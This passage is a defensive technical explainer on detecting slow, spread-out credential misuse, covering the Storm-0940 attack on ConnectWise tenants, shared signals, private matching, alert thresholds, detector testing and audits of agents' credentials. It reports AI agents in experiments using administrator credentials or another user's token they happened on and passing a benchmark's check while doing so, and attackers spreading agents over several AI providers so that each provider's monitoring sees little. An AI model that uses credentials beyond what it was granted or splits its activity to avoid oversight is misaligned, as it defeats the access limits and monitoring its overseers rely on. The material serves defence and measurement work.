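Storm-0940 also ran an ordinary password spray from 10 to 14 October, and the two operations looked very different:

| | Password spray | Stolen application credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 327 accounts at 8 organisations | More than 2,250 tenants |
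| Attempts | Over 151,000 failures, about 460 per account | Over 200 in one burst of under four minutes; no total published |
| Result | No successes; almost 98 per cent locked out | Successful sign-ins in at least 162 tenants |
| Would a per-account limit on failures stop it? | Yes | No |

The spray reached 2,900 failures a minute on 11 October, and 48 accounts had more than 1,000 failures each. An ordinary lockout rule is designed to stop this kind of attack and evidently worked. The application credentials were valid, so where a customer had approved the application, they produced no failures to trigger a lockout.

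Some reports merge the spray with the activity involving the 2,250 tenants. Business Today's *AI Powered hackers, 2,900 attempts a minute* says that the agents signed in to customer tenants at up to 2,900 attempts a minute and that more than 151,000 sign-ins failed. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) also applies the rate to the 2,250 tenants. The confusion seems to have begun with Microsoft's blog post. A sentence from the post, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), pairs the 2,250 tenants with 2,900 attempts a minute, although the same post gives that rate as the peak of the spray. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) separates the two and notes that the spray produced no successful sign-in.

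Anyone who designs a detector from the merged version will look for thousands of failures a minute, but the operation that succeeded caused few failures at a typical victim.

### How many tenants the attacker entered

By the evening of 16 October, Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins in 162 tenants. A day later it reported sign-in activity from the attacker's address in almost 1,000 tenants, with successful sign-ins in over 300 of them. Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk* reported this as more than 300 organisations broken into.

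The larger figures are uncertain. Help Net Security also attributes them to activity from the attackers' address, but then says that the activity came from Microsoft's internal cloud network and that Huntress had not established that the same operator was responsible. These two descriptions of the source contradict each other. If the traffic came from inside Microsoft's cloud, some of the 300 successes may have been ordinary backups, because the real application works from there. The 162 confirmed tenants are the safest minimum.

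A successful sign-in also doesn't show that the attacker took anything, as Microsoft cautions in a passage quoted in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026). Huntress found no sign of access to email or files in the one tenant it examined in detail, but Microsoft doesn't record some kinds of reads by applications.

### Stolen sessions replayed over ten weeks

A slower campaign ran from 14 July to 22 September 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* (2026) reports that Huntress counted 497 successful sign-ins at 79 organisations. The attacker mostly used fake sign-in pages that relayed the real ones. After the victim typed the password and passed the second-factor check, the relay kept the token Microsoft issued. The attacker then replayed many stolen tokens at many organisations, which Huntress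 calls "token spraying" because it resembles password spraying.

The attacker averaged about seven successes a day across all the victims, or one every 11 days at each organisation. But an automated program made hundreds of successful sign-ins at nearly 30 organisations in four days from 11 September, so the other weeks must have been much quieter. The attacker also made more than 200,000 failed attempts, and Microsoft's own detection flagged several of the addresses. None of the published details suggests that AI agents took part.

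The attacker used six addresses over four phases, some of them separated by pauses of a week or two. Huntress said that blocking any one address would have stopped one phase at most. All six addresses belonged to the same block of 256 neighbouring addresses. A firm that saw several phases could have noticed this and blocked the whole range, but a company targeted in only one phase would have seen only one address.

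### Who can see what

No single observer has all the evidence:

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| One service | Requests to that service, often in detail | The agent's use of other services |
| Customer organisation | Its own services, agents and task records | Other organisations |
| Software vendor | Its own servers and scheduled jobs | Sign-ins with its credentials from elsewhere |
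| Identity provider | Sign-ins across all its tenants | Keys that services check themselves, and the purpose of a task |
| Monitoring firm | Detailed logs from its customers | Organisations that are not customers |
| Hosting company | Who rents an address | What happens inside the victims' accounts |
| AI provider | Instructions to its model, and tool results | Agents that run on other models |

An identity provider is in the best position to detect spread-out sign-ins, and the total of 2,250 tenants came from one, Microsoft. A monitoring firm sees only a sample of organisations. To notice a connection, it needs at least two of its customers to be among the organisations an attacker touches. The table below shows the chance of this, assuming the attacker picks targets at random.

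| Organisations touched | Firm watches 2% of them | Firm watches 7% | Firm watches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 15% | 85% |
| 20 | 6% | 41% | 99% |
| 50 | 26% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 60% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Huntress' 162 confirmed tenants are about 7 per cent of Microsoft's 2,250, although one figure counts successes and the other attempts. With that coverage, a monitoring firm would be likely to see two or more victims of a campaign against 50 organisations, but would usually see fewer than two if the campaign was against 20. Seeing the same address twice is also weak evidence if it belongs to a popular proxy.

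A hosting company sees few details of an attack but can cut the attacker off. Huntress' *No (Bad) CAP* describes a spray that made more than 81 million login attempts against its customers in two weeks of June and broke into at least 78 Microsoft accounts. The attacks stopped when the hosting company, LSHIY, ended service to the users responsible for the addresses the attacks came from.

An agent that signs in once at each of 500 companies leaves one entry in each company's log, but its AI provider may see instructions and notes that list all 500. Anthropic estimates in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that an attacker used its model to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Over ten days of investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, worked with the authorities and notified affected organisations, which could then search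 their logs for the activity.

Attackers can limit what each AI provider sees by using several models. Unit 42, a threat-research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an operator who ran an agent on DeepSeek and had also configured Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. The operator made limited use of Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly to test connections and proxies, so Anthropic would have seen little of the attacks. If an operator runs an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI provider sees what the model does.

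### What a shared signal contains

The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Framework*, which became a final standard in 2025, lets one organisation tell another that something about an account or session has changed. The sender is called the transmitter and the recipient the receiver. It works as follows:

1. The receiver, say a file-sharing service, sets up a stream with the transmitter, say a company's identity provider, and lists the kinds of event it wants.
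2. The two agree on which people, applications or sessions the stream covers.
3. When an event occurs, the transmitter signs a short message about it, called a security event token. It either sends the message at once or holds it until the receiver asks.
4. The receiver checks the signature and decides what to do, such as ending a session.

In the earlier example, an agent shared a contract with an outside address under Okafor's authority. If the company then stopped the agent's session, the message to the file-sharing service might look like this, with the long official event name shortened:

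```
{
  "iss": "company-idp",              // transmitter
  "aud": "file-sharing",             // intended receiver
  "iat": 1794504600,                 // issued 12 November 2026, 17:30 UTC
  "jti": "evt-9031",                 // identifier of this message
  "sub_id": {                        // whom or what the event concerns
    "format": "complex",
    "user":    { "format": "opaque", "id": "u-204" },
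    "session": { "format": "opaque", "id": "s-7741" }
  },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "initiating_entity": "policy"  // a rule triggered it
    }
  }
}
```

Naming the session matters here. A message that named only the user could lead the service to sign Okafor out as well.

Other standard events report a changed or compromised credential, a disabled account, or a new risk level. They are most useful after someone has reached a conclusion about the credential or account. Help Net Security notes that tokens issued before ConnectWise shut down its applications might still work until they expired. A revocation message could stop such tokens from working at any service that receives and acts on it.

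The framework is less suited to finding a spread-out attack. Each message concerns a particular account, application, session or tenant, and goes only to receivers that have an agreed stream with the sender. Two hundred companies that each had one slightly odd sign-in would probably send nothing, because none would have concluded that anything was wrong. Even if they did report a change in risk level, a receiver would still have to combine their messages to find the attack.

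### Sharing indicators

An indicator is a trait that others can search for, such as a network address or a browser string. After Huntress published the attacker's address, any of ConnectWise's customers could look for it in their own logs.

Monitoring firms can automate this. Huntress (2026) announced in November that when it confirms an address belongs to an attacker's infrastructure, it blocks that address the same day in every eligible Microsoft 365 tenant that has opted in. The firm says it can see nearly 300,000 businesses. Because of the ConnectWise investigation, it also extended its monitoring to sign-ins by application identities.

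Sharing an attacker's IP address with other organisations helps only until the attacker switches to another, and the token sprayer had six. Traits that are harder to change stay useful for longer. In the ConnectWise sweep, a rule such as "this application signs in only from Microsoft's cloud" would have flagged sign-ins from the first hosting address and any later one. The vendor can supply that rule before an attack, and customers can check their own sign-ins against it without sharing any logs.

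Indicators should also include the time of observation, the kind of evidence and the name of the first observer. Otherwise, if five firms repeat one report, a sixth may count it as five sightings.

### Matching records without revealing them

Organisations may want to know whether they have seen the same password, IP address or payment card without giving each other their full lists. Exchanging ordinary hashes has the same weakness for IP addresses as for customer numbers, because someone can hash every possible value and look for matches. Most of these logs contain IPv4 addresses, and there are only about 4.3 billion of them.

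Private matching avoids this. One simple method uses the fact that two exponents can be applied in either order, so (xᵃ)ᵇ equals (xᵇ)ᵃ. Suppose company A wants to know whether its item x is on company B's list.

1. A turns x into a number, raises it to a secret power a, and sends the result to B.
2. B raises that result to its own secret power b and returns it. B also sends every item on its list, each raised to b.
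3. A raises the items on B's list to a and looks for a match.

In a toy version, both companies keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. A's item is 4 and its secret power is 3, so A calculates 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder, 18. B's secret power is 7, and 18⁷ leaves 6. If B also has the item 4, it calculates 4⁷ and sends the remainder, 8. A then calculates 8³, which also leaves 6, so the items match. If B's item were 9, A would end up with 18 and see no match. Real systems use numbers so large that neither side can work out the other's secret power.

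A learns whether there is a match and how long B's list is, while B doesn't learn A's item. A can still test thousands of guesses, so B has to limit the number of queries.

*Detecting Stuffing of a User's Credentials at Her Own Accounts* (Wang and Reiter, 2020) applies a more elaborate form of private matching to credential stuffing. When someone tries a wrong password on an account in suspicious circumstances, such as from an unfamiliar place, the website stores that password for that user. If someone later signs in suspiciously at another site with the correct password, that site privately queries the others to check whether the same password recently failed there for the same user. If it failed at enough of them, the sign-in was probably credential stuffing.

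Suppose an attacker has Lena Novak's leaked password and tries it at one shop a week. It fails at shops 1, 2 and 3 and works at shop 4. Each failure looks like a forgotten password, and shop 4 alone sees only a successful sign-in from a new device. If the shops share evidence of failed attempts and the threshold is three matches, shop 4 can block the sign-in, even though the attempts took a month. If the password had worked at the first shop, there would have been no earlier failures to match.

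Novak may also enter one shop's password at another, as many people do. Wang and Reiter try to exclude such errors by counting only login attempts that look unusual for the user. If she does this while travelling with a new phone, the system may still mistake her for an attacker.

Each site stores its suspicious passwords in a cuckoo filter, a compact table of short fingerprints, to keep queries small. The filter sometimes reports a match by accident. Wang and Reiter estimated that even a small installation could handle the combined logins of US airlines, hotels, retailers and consumer banks. Their accuracy figures come from a mathematical model of users and attackers, so real sites might do better or worse. Each site also has to guard a collection of wrong passwords, many of which may be correct on other sites.

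This design would not have detected the ConnectWise attack, since the stolen credentials worked wherever customers had approved the application. It doesn't suit password spraying either, because the protocol compares only attempts on the same person's accounts. For those cases, organisations need to add counts together, which they can also do privately. Suppose companies A, B and C saw 2, 1 and 3 first uses from one hosting company. Each pair agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts:

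| Company | True count | Masks | Number it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +417 and +88 | 507 |
| B | 1 | −417 and +251 | −165 |
| C | 3 | −88 and −251 | −336 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The masks cancel when the reports are added, so whoever collects them learns the total of 6 but not each member's count. The collector could then run a cumulative sum on the daily total. But nobody can check the individual counts, and one faulty or dishonest member can ruin the total.

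### What sharing costs

Sign-in logs show when people work, where they travel and which services they use. Private matching reduces what companies reveal, but investigating a match usually requires the underlying records. It is sensible for companies to share counts or fingerprints first and request detailed entries for a few accounts later.

Delay matters most in fast attacks. The main sweep that Huntress saw lasted 2 hours and 21 minutes, so even a same-day block would probably have come too late for most victims. ConnectWise shut off access to Cloud Backup at 05:00 UTC on 17 October, about 47 hours after the sweep began. If an attacker enters one tenant a day, a two-day delay after discovery means about two more victims, though discovery would take much longer.

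A wrong report can harm many companies at once. Huntress saw other ConnectWise applications give themselves administrator roles in roughly 50 organisations, which looks like an attack. But the program's signature matched ConnectWise's own, and Huntress thought ConnectWise's automation was probably responsible, though ConnectWise hadn't confirmed it. A rule that automatically disabled every application with this behaviour might have broken a legitimate tool in all of those organisations during an emergency. If a firm distributes ten blocks a day and 1 per cent are wrong, it sends about 36 wrong blocks a year to all its customers. Making blocks expire after a few weeks and providing a quick way to report mistakes would limit the damage.

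Bringing data and access together also creates an attractive target. A few of ConnectWise's credentials gave access to at least 162 customers' tenants. Monitoring firms can be targets too. In one tenant, the attacker added credentials to two trusted applications, one of which was Huntress' own. In June, an attacker had broken into Klue, a company whose software connects to customers' sales systems, and changed its code to collect their access tokens. TechNadu's *Klue Supply Chain Breach* reports that Huntress was among the companies that lost data, including business contacts and price quotes. The attacker got in with an old credential that Klue created for an abandoned project. A firm that holds many companies' sign-in logs should therefore have permission to read those logs and very little else, although this means it can't block anything itself.

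### What AI companies were sharing by late 2026

AI companies mostly shared the results of investigations. Anthropic said in its February report on distillation that it was passing technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities.

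None of these announcements describes a live exchange in which providers compare weak signals from individual accounts. An operator with 40 accounts at each of five providers could therefore look like five small, unrelated groups. The providers could use an old technique to privately match payment cards, phone numbers or fingerprints of repeated prompts. They would first have to agree on how to treat honest customers, because a programmer who compares five models for work will also use the same card and prompts at all five.

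## Setting alert thresholds and testing the detection

Someone has to examine the alerts, and when misuse is rare, most of them can be false even if the detector is accurate. Suppose a large organisation's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are misuse, and a detector catches 99 per cent of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of ordinary sessions. On an average day, it flags 9.9 of the 10 misuse sessions and about 1,000 of the other 999,990. An analyst therefore has about 1,010 alerts to examine, and only about 1 per cent of them are misuse.

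The cause is the base rate, the proportion of all sessions that are misuse. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works through the same argument for a small office that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting 10 records. If the detector catches all 20 of those records and wrongly flags one ordinary record in 100,000, about 66 per cent of its alarms are true. Catching only 70 per cent of the 20 lowers that share to 58 per cent. But wrongly flagging one ordinary record in 1,000 lowers it to about 2 per cent, even if the detector catches all 20.

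Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of people who run power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

### Adding a second signal

Suppose the detector above looks at where each session signs in from. The organisation adds a check on the kinds of data the session reads, which flags 90 per cent of misuse and 1 per cent of ordinary sessions, and raises an alert only when both flag the same session. If the two are independent, the 1,000 false alerts fall to 10:

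| What raises an alert | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in location alone | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Location and data, independent | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |
| Location and program version, related | 8.9 | 300 | 3% |

In exchange, the organisation misses one more case a day. In the last row, the organisation instead checks for an unfamiliar program version, using the same sign-in log. That check may also flag 1 per cent of ordinary sessions overall, but it might flag 30 per cent of those that already have an unfamiliar location, because the agent platform often installs new software the same morning it moves to new machines.

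Signals from one log often share causes like this. Before relying on a combination, the organisation should measure how often the added check flags sessions that the detector has already flagged. Nearly all of those 1,000 daily alerts are false, so one day's alerts give a rough estimate without anyone having to separate true alerts from false ones. Access to a decoy credential is closer to an independent signal, because software updates and busy weeks don't cause it.

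### Choosing the threshold

Most detectors give each session a score and raise an alert above some threshold. Here are four possible settings, with invented figures for the same 1,000,000 sessions:

| Threshold | Misuse caught, of 10 | False alerts a day | Total alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Strict | 7 | 20 | 27 |
| Loose | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| Very loose | 9.9 | 1,000 | About 1,010 |

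If an alert takes 20 minutes to examine, one analyst can handle about 20 a day. A team of two can therefore use the strict setting but not the loose one.

Weighing costs may favour a different row. Suppose each alert costs $25 to examine and each missed case costs $10,000. Moving from strict to loose adds 182 alerts and catches two more cases, at about $2,300 per extra case, well below the cost of missing one. Moving from loose to very loose adds about 800 alerts and catches only 0.9 more cases, at about $22,000 per extra case, which is more than a missed case costs. The average cost per case caught would be misleading here, because it is only about $2,550 at the very loose setting when easy and hard cases are counted together. In this example the organisation should hire more analysts or automate the first look at each alert so that it can use the loose setting, and use the strict setting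 until then.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma, that acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms. Waiting does little harm when misuse is slow. If an agent reads one customer record a day, holding a weak alert for a week to see whether another follows lets it read about seven records. In the key vault intrusion, where data started to leave within five minutes, waiting a week would have meant losing everything.

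### Ranking groups of linked events

Analysts can find more misuse in the same number of alerts if each alert covers a group of linked events. Suppose a check flags half of the actions in misused tasks and 10 per cent of those in ordinary tasks. Each flagged action multiplies the odds of misuse by five, and each unflagged action multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. If one task in 10,000 is misuse, one flagged action on its own raises the chance to only about 1 in 2,000. For a task with ten actions, six of them flagged, the odds are 5⁶ × 0.56⁴ ÷ 10,000, or about 0.15 to 1, which is a 13 per cent chance. This calculation assumes that the actions are independent, so in practice the score is better for ranking tasks than as a literal probability.

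Counting only the flags would rank the longest tasks highest. A backup check with 3,000 legitimate actions would collect about 300 flags. Letting unflagged actions lower the score avoids this.

Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021), in *Hopper*, tested a ranking of this kind at Dropbox, a file-storage company. They joined logins into paths to catch intruders who use stolen credentials to move from machine to machine inside a network. Hopper raises an alert when a path clearly switches to someone else's credentials and reaches a machine that the original user had not accessed before. For ambiguous paths, the security team sets a daily budget of alerts. Hopper scores each of these paths by how rare its steps are and raises an alert if it ranks among the most suspicious paths of the past 30 days. With a budget of five alerts a day, a path must rank in the top 150 (30 × 5).

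Hopper caught 309 of 327 test attacks, with about nine false alarms a day. An earlier detector that scored logins one at a time raised nearly eight times as many false alarms when set to catch the same number. Of the 18 attacks that Hopper missed, nine involved wrong information about a machine or its owner. The other nine followed routes that the legitimate user had taken on at least three earlier days, and Hopper would have caught them if it had been allowed 11 alerts a day.

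Hopper links logins only within a window of hours, so it would not link steps a week apart. Ho and colleagues designed it to detect attackers who move between machines manually, not software that spreads by itself. To detect slow misuse by agents, a system would have to link steps using something that lasts longer than that window, such as a task identifier.

### A test with synthetic campaigns

Dropbox knew of no real attack of this kind in its logs, so Ho and colleagues inserted 326 synthetic ones. The remaining test attack came from the company's red team, staff who attack their own employer with permission. A similar test for slow misuse could go like this:

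1. Divide the logs by date. Use the earliest months to learn what is normal, the next few to choose the threshold, and the last to test. Ho and colleagues used two months to start the system and the next 13 to test it.
2. Remove known incidents from the months used for learning. Leave doubtful events in the test months, because the detector will meet such events in real use.
3. Write synthetic campaigns that vary the attempts per day, the number of accounts and the duration separately. Include some that use valid credentials and cause no failures.
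4. Insert each campaign at a random date and run the detector forward one day at a time, using only what it would have known on that day.
5. Run the same weeks again without the campaign. An alarm that occurs in both runs is a coincidence.
6. Fix all the settings, then ask someone who knows them to design campaigns that avoid detection. Ho and colleagues did not look at the red team's data until they had frozen their design.

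The results table should have a row for each kind of campaign. The invented figures below are in line with the averages given earlier for a cumulative sum with k = 10 and h = 112, in an organisation with 500 failed sign-ins a day:

| Attempts a day | Accounts tried | Duration | Campaigns caught, of 100 | Alarms in the same weeks without a campaign, of 100 | Median time to detection | Attempts by then |
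|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,400 | 7 days | 100 | 1 | 1 day | 200 |
| 20 | 280 | 14 days | 74 | 2 | 8 days | 160 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 60 days | 100 | 10 | 10 days | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 60 days | 40 | 10 | 26 days | 130 |
| 5 | 900 | 180 days | 78 | 26 | 58 days | 290 |

The median covers only the campaigns that the detector caught. Under the table, the testers should state the false alarms per week, here about 0.01, and the smallest campaign caught. They should also define "caught", for example as detecting at least 90 in 100 campaigns of that size. By that standard, the smallest campaign caught over 60 days makes 20 attempts a day, though the true minimum may lie between 5 and 20, where nobody tested.

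The column for weeks without a campaign matters most in the last row. The detector there caught 78 campaigns in 100, but it would have raised an alarm in 26 of those 100 periods even without a campaign. Sample size also matters. If a detector catches 90 campaigns in 100, its true rate could be anywhere from about 83 to 94 per cent, and ten campaigns per row would be too few for a useful estimate.

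### Common errors

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. Several of these mistakes are especially harmful in tests of slow-misuse detection.

**Training and testing on the same weeks.** Many researchers shuffle their data and set aside a random fifth for testing. If a campaign made one attempt a day for 100 days, about 80 attempts would end up in the training data, and the detector would be tested on the other 20 from a campaign it had already seen. Splitting the data by date avoids this if no campaign continues past the split date.

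If the labels come from the detector being tested, the test measures only whether the detector's results are consistent with each other. Javed called removing slow attackers from the laboratory's logs a "circular problem" because the work was meant to find them. Removing machines that never logged in successfully only approximated this, so Javed also checked by hand the machines whose logins failed at least 95 per cent of the time.

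Reports of compromised accounts are an independent source of labels, but their dates are unreliable. At one of the two universities that Islam and colleagues studied, analysts estimated that 90 per cent of reports came within 61 hours of the attack. Counting from the last successful login before each report, 90 per cent came within 46 days. A test that uses these reports to date the start of misuse could be wrong by weeks.

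If every test attack is fast and all ordinary use is slow, a detector can score well by measuring speed. Arp and colleagues demonstrated the same effect with phone apps. They trained a malware detector on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and it found 96 per cent of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it found 85 per cent. The web address of Google Play had been one of the five features that best distinguished harmless apps, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from. Similarly, if the log entries inserted for a synthetic campaign all lack a field that real entries have, the detector may learn to look for the missing field.

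**Undetected attacks in the "clean" logs.** If an unknown campaign is under way in the learning months, the detector learns to treat it as normal, as can also happen with an average that the detector keeps updating. If the campaign starts only in the test months, the detector might catch it, but the testers would count the alert as a false alarm. Ho and colleagues accepted this risk and counted every alert unrelated to the red team as false. Checking a random sample of the "false" alarms by hand gives some idea of how many were real attacks.

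Arp and colleagues also warn against choosing the threshold on the test data. A threshold chosen that way fits chance patterns in the weeks the data covers, so the detector will probably do worse in later weeks.

### SSHafe and its live trial

In *SSHafe*, Mitra, Mandal and colleagues (2026) present a detector for password guessing over SSH as an answer to attackers who slow down or spread their attempts over many addresses. The system reads a server's sign-in log and calculates features such as the number of attempts, the share of failures and the number of usernames over the last 30, 60 and 300 seconds. A machine-learning model turns these into a score from 0 to 1. When the score indicates an attack on a valid account, the system turns off password sign-in for that account until the owner sets a new password. Mitra and colleagues report 99.96 per cent accuracy.

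That figure comes from data in which 90 per cent of the records were brute-force attacks, many at three to five attempts a second, whereas in the first example above one session in 100,000 was misuse. The researchers tested the model by dividing the data into five parts and holding out each in turn, rather than training on earlier weeks and testing on later ones. They chose a threshold of 0.7 because it gave the best F1 score (which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are true), apparently on the test data.

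In the first part of the live trial, the researchers attacked their own cloud server 15 times with the password-guessing program Hydra. SSHafe detected each attack within ten seconds. This is good evidence that it stops fast guessing against one account, although 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 82 per cent. In the second part, they left the server exposed to the internet for two weeks. They say it withstood real attacks, but don't report how many there were, how many SSHafe missed or how many false alarms it raised.

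Mitra and colleagues did not test slow, distributed attacks. Their paper includes an extract from real server logs in which one address makes 14 failed attempts in 24 minutes on 12 usernames, including "admin", "postgres" and "minecraft". This is almost certainly an attack, but SSHafe scores the attempts between 0.02 and 0.23 and flags none of them. A second address then tries the username "user" every second or two, and its score reaches 1.0 on the second attempt.

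The difference arises because SSHafe's longest window is five minutes, so a spray of one guess per account per day appears as a single failed sign-in, just as a typing mistake would. Better training data would not fix this, because the features don't contain the evidence. SSHafe seems useful against bursts, but an organisation that needs to catch slow guessing would have to add a detector that analyses weeks of sign-ins.

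### Test data for agents

A search for datasets from 2025 and 2026 found none adequate for testing how well detectors catch slow credential misuse by agents. Such a dataset would need to cover months of ordinary work by many agents, record the agent and task behind each use of a credential, and include labelled misuse at realistic rates. The closest material consists of short experiments.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) placed an administrator credential where database agents might find it. In the main set of 4,032 trials, the credential appeared in the output of an agent's tool 106 times, and the agent used it in 24 of those trials. In 18 of the 24, the database had rejected a change that the task required. In a separate set of 288 trials, no agent used a credential it had found, but in 127 the agent retried under a username it guessed, such as "admin" or "root".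 The automatic scoring missed four of the 24 uses because, on one database system, it did not check the account the credential belonged to.

*Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested agents whose stored memory contained another user's valid token with no owner's name on it. All seven agents used that token in at least 28 of 35 runs, and none did without the stored record. In 29 runs, three of the agents passed the benchmark's official check while using someone else's token. Developers who label runs as proper behaviour because they passed the check would train their detector to ignore this misuse.

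These experiments show what agents do with credentials they come across, but not what a month of such activity looks like in the logs of 200 services. An organisation can approximate this by recording the steps of a test agent that misuses credentials and inserting them into its own logs, days apart. This is a reasonable substitute, though a real slow agent may leave a different pattern, because it would restart many times and might repeat steps it had forgotten.

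### What detection achieves against an attacker who slows down

Any attacker can avoid a threshold by doing less, but a well-tested detector can limit how much the attacker gains each month. Arp and colleagues recommend testing against an opponent who knows the detector and adapts to it. Islam and colleagues left evasion to future work.

Javed calculated such a limit for the laboratory's detector, which looked for 10 extra failures per 100 logins. At about 500 logins a day, an attacker could make at most about 45 guesses a day on average without detection. The true limit is probably lower, because the cumulative sum starts to climb at an excess of 5 per 100. What 45 failures a day are worth depends on the attacker's passwords:

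- An attacker who tries common passwords makes about 1,350 guesses a month. At the earlier rate of roughly 2,000 failures per account opened, that is less than one account a month.
- An attacker with leaked passwords that work 15 per cent of the time, as in two of the attacks that Islam and colleagues found, would open about eight accounts a day with the same number of failures.
- An attacker with valid credentials causes no failures, so this limit doesn't apply.

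For valid credentials, the limit can instead be based on a count of first uses. With the settings given earlier, an attacker who enters two new accounts a day would go undetected for about two months on average and reach about 120 accounts. That is ample for an attacker who wants one particular contract, though it is a slow way to copy everything.

A month without alarms is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If an organisation thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody is trying five passwords a day, 60 days without an alarm should lower that estimate only to about 7 per cent, based on the results table. For a campaign of 20 attempts a day, the same 60 days should lower it almost to zero.

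Vendors sometimes quote the percentage of unflagged activity that is harmless, but this measure is nearly useless because so few records belong to intrusions. On Axelsson's figures, a detector that never raised an alarm would score about 99.998 per cent. A security team's monthly report would be more informative if it listed the campaigns that the detector would almost certainly have caught and those it would probably have missed.

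## Auditing an agent's use of its credentials

A detector raises alerts only about the kinds of activity it tests for. In an audit, somebody starts from the credentials an agent can use and finds out what the agent did with each one and why. This suits slow misuse, because an auditor can examine a year of activity in one go if the logs reach back that far. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every credential the agent can reach.
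2. Compare what the organisation granted, what the agent used and what its tasks required.
3. Explain every use that has no matching task.
4. Check the agent's own log against a record that the agent cannot write.
5. Examine a sample of the remaining uses.

### Listing what the agent can reach

The credential broker's records and the identity provider's list of permissions cover only what somebody deliberately gave the agent, but the agent can also use any other credential it can read. The auditor therefore has to search the files on the agent's machine, old versions of code, and environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. A real intrusion suggests other places to search. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* describes a lone attacker who used AI tools to look for secrets in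 an Amazon cloud environment, searching stored files, application databases and two Amazon services that hold secrets and settings.

Some credentials give access to others. If an agent has the key to a vault that holds 20 passwords, it can reach 21 credentials. Permission to change credentials also extends an agent's access. In July, Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) noted that administrators could still give an agent permissions that let it change the sign-in credentials of any user in the tenant. Such an agent can in effect reach every user's account, even if it holds only one credential.

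Microsoft's Entra ID has a separate kind of identity for agents. An administrator creates a blueprint, which is a template for agents with the same purpose, and then creates individual agent identities from it. Only the blueprint holds credentials, and anyone who can sign in as the blueprint can get a token for any of its agents. Entra's administration pages list blueprints and agents along with their permissions, but they can miss agents that developers built the older way, as ordinary application identities. *Detecting AI agents and non-human identities in Microsoft Sentinel*, a forum post by Marcel_Graewer (2026), calls this a blind spot.

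Blueprints from outside suppliers are harder to audit because the supplier manages their credentials, which don't appear in the customer's tenant. The customer can search its sign-in log for supplier blueprints that signed in with a secret, but as Datadog Security Labs point out, this finds only secrets that somebody has already used. It would miss a spare secret that an attacker has added but not yet used. For its own blueprints, the customer can list the secrets directly and check who added each one.

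### Granted, used and required

Suppose an auditor examines 90 days of work by the backup-checking agent. The agent can reach 40 credentials: 22 from the broker, 7 in files and environment variables, and 11 in a vault it can open. It used 12 of them, and its tasks required 9 of those 12.

| Credentials | Number | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Used and required | 9 | Keep them, perhaps with narrower permissions |
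| Used but not required | 3 | Explain each use |
| Not used and not required | 28 | Consider withdrawing them |
| Required but not used | 0 | Find out how the agent did the task |

The last row is empty, but any entry in it would be worth investigating. If a task required the orders database and the log shows no use of the orders credential, then the agent didn't do the task, used another credential, or did the work without leaving a log entry.

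Withdrawing 28 credentials would remove 70 per cent of what a thief could take from this agent. The auditor should first ask the owners about yearly jobs, which may not appear in 90 days of logs, and then disable the credentials for a while before deleting them. Leaving them active is risky. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding the same gaps in security programs* (2026) describes a ransomware attack that began with an account a company had created for a supplier and never deactivated.

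The auditor should also compare the permissions each credential grants with the ones the agent uses. If the agent only ever reads from a database but its credential also allows deletions, the agent needs the credential but with fewer permissions.

Deciding what a task requires takes judgement, and automated tools are not yet good at it. Zhao reran a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations, some of which gave the agent more privilege than its task needed. A set of five rules based on industry guidance had an overall F1 score of 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging every configuration. The rules did better than flagging everything on four of the six data sources and slightly worse on the other two. Such a tool can help an auditor decide which agents to examine first, but it can't make the list of required credentials.

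### Explaining the three unexpected credentials

An explanation should come from a record other than the agent's own account of its purpose. In the example, the three credentials might turn out like this:

- The agent used a key for a test database 41 times, always during the nightly check. A developer had added the test database to the job without updating the task record. The auditor corrects the record, and the key joins the nine required ones.
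- It used a token for the support system once. The agent trace contains a request from Joy Okafor to look up a ticket, and she confirms it. The auditor withdraws the token because she can approve a new one if she needs it again.
- Somebody used a cloud storage key on 3 and 9 November, from a machine that doesn't belong to the agent platform. The agent's log contains neither use. The auditor treats this as probable theft and begins tracing what the key opened.

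A detector that looks for large numbers would have noticed the test database long before the storage key.

### What it takes to check a claim

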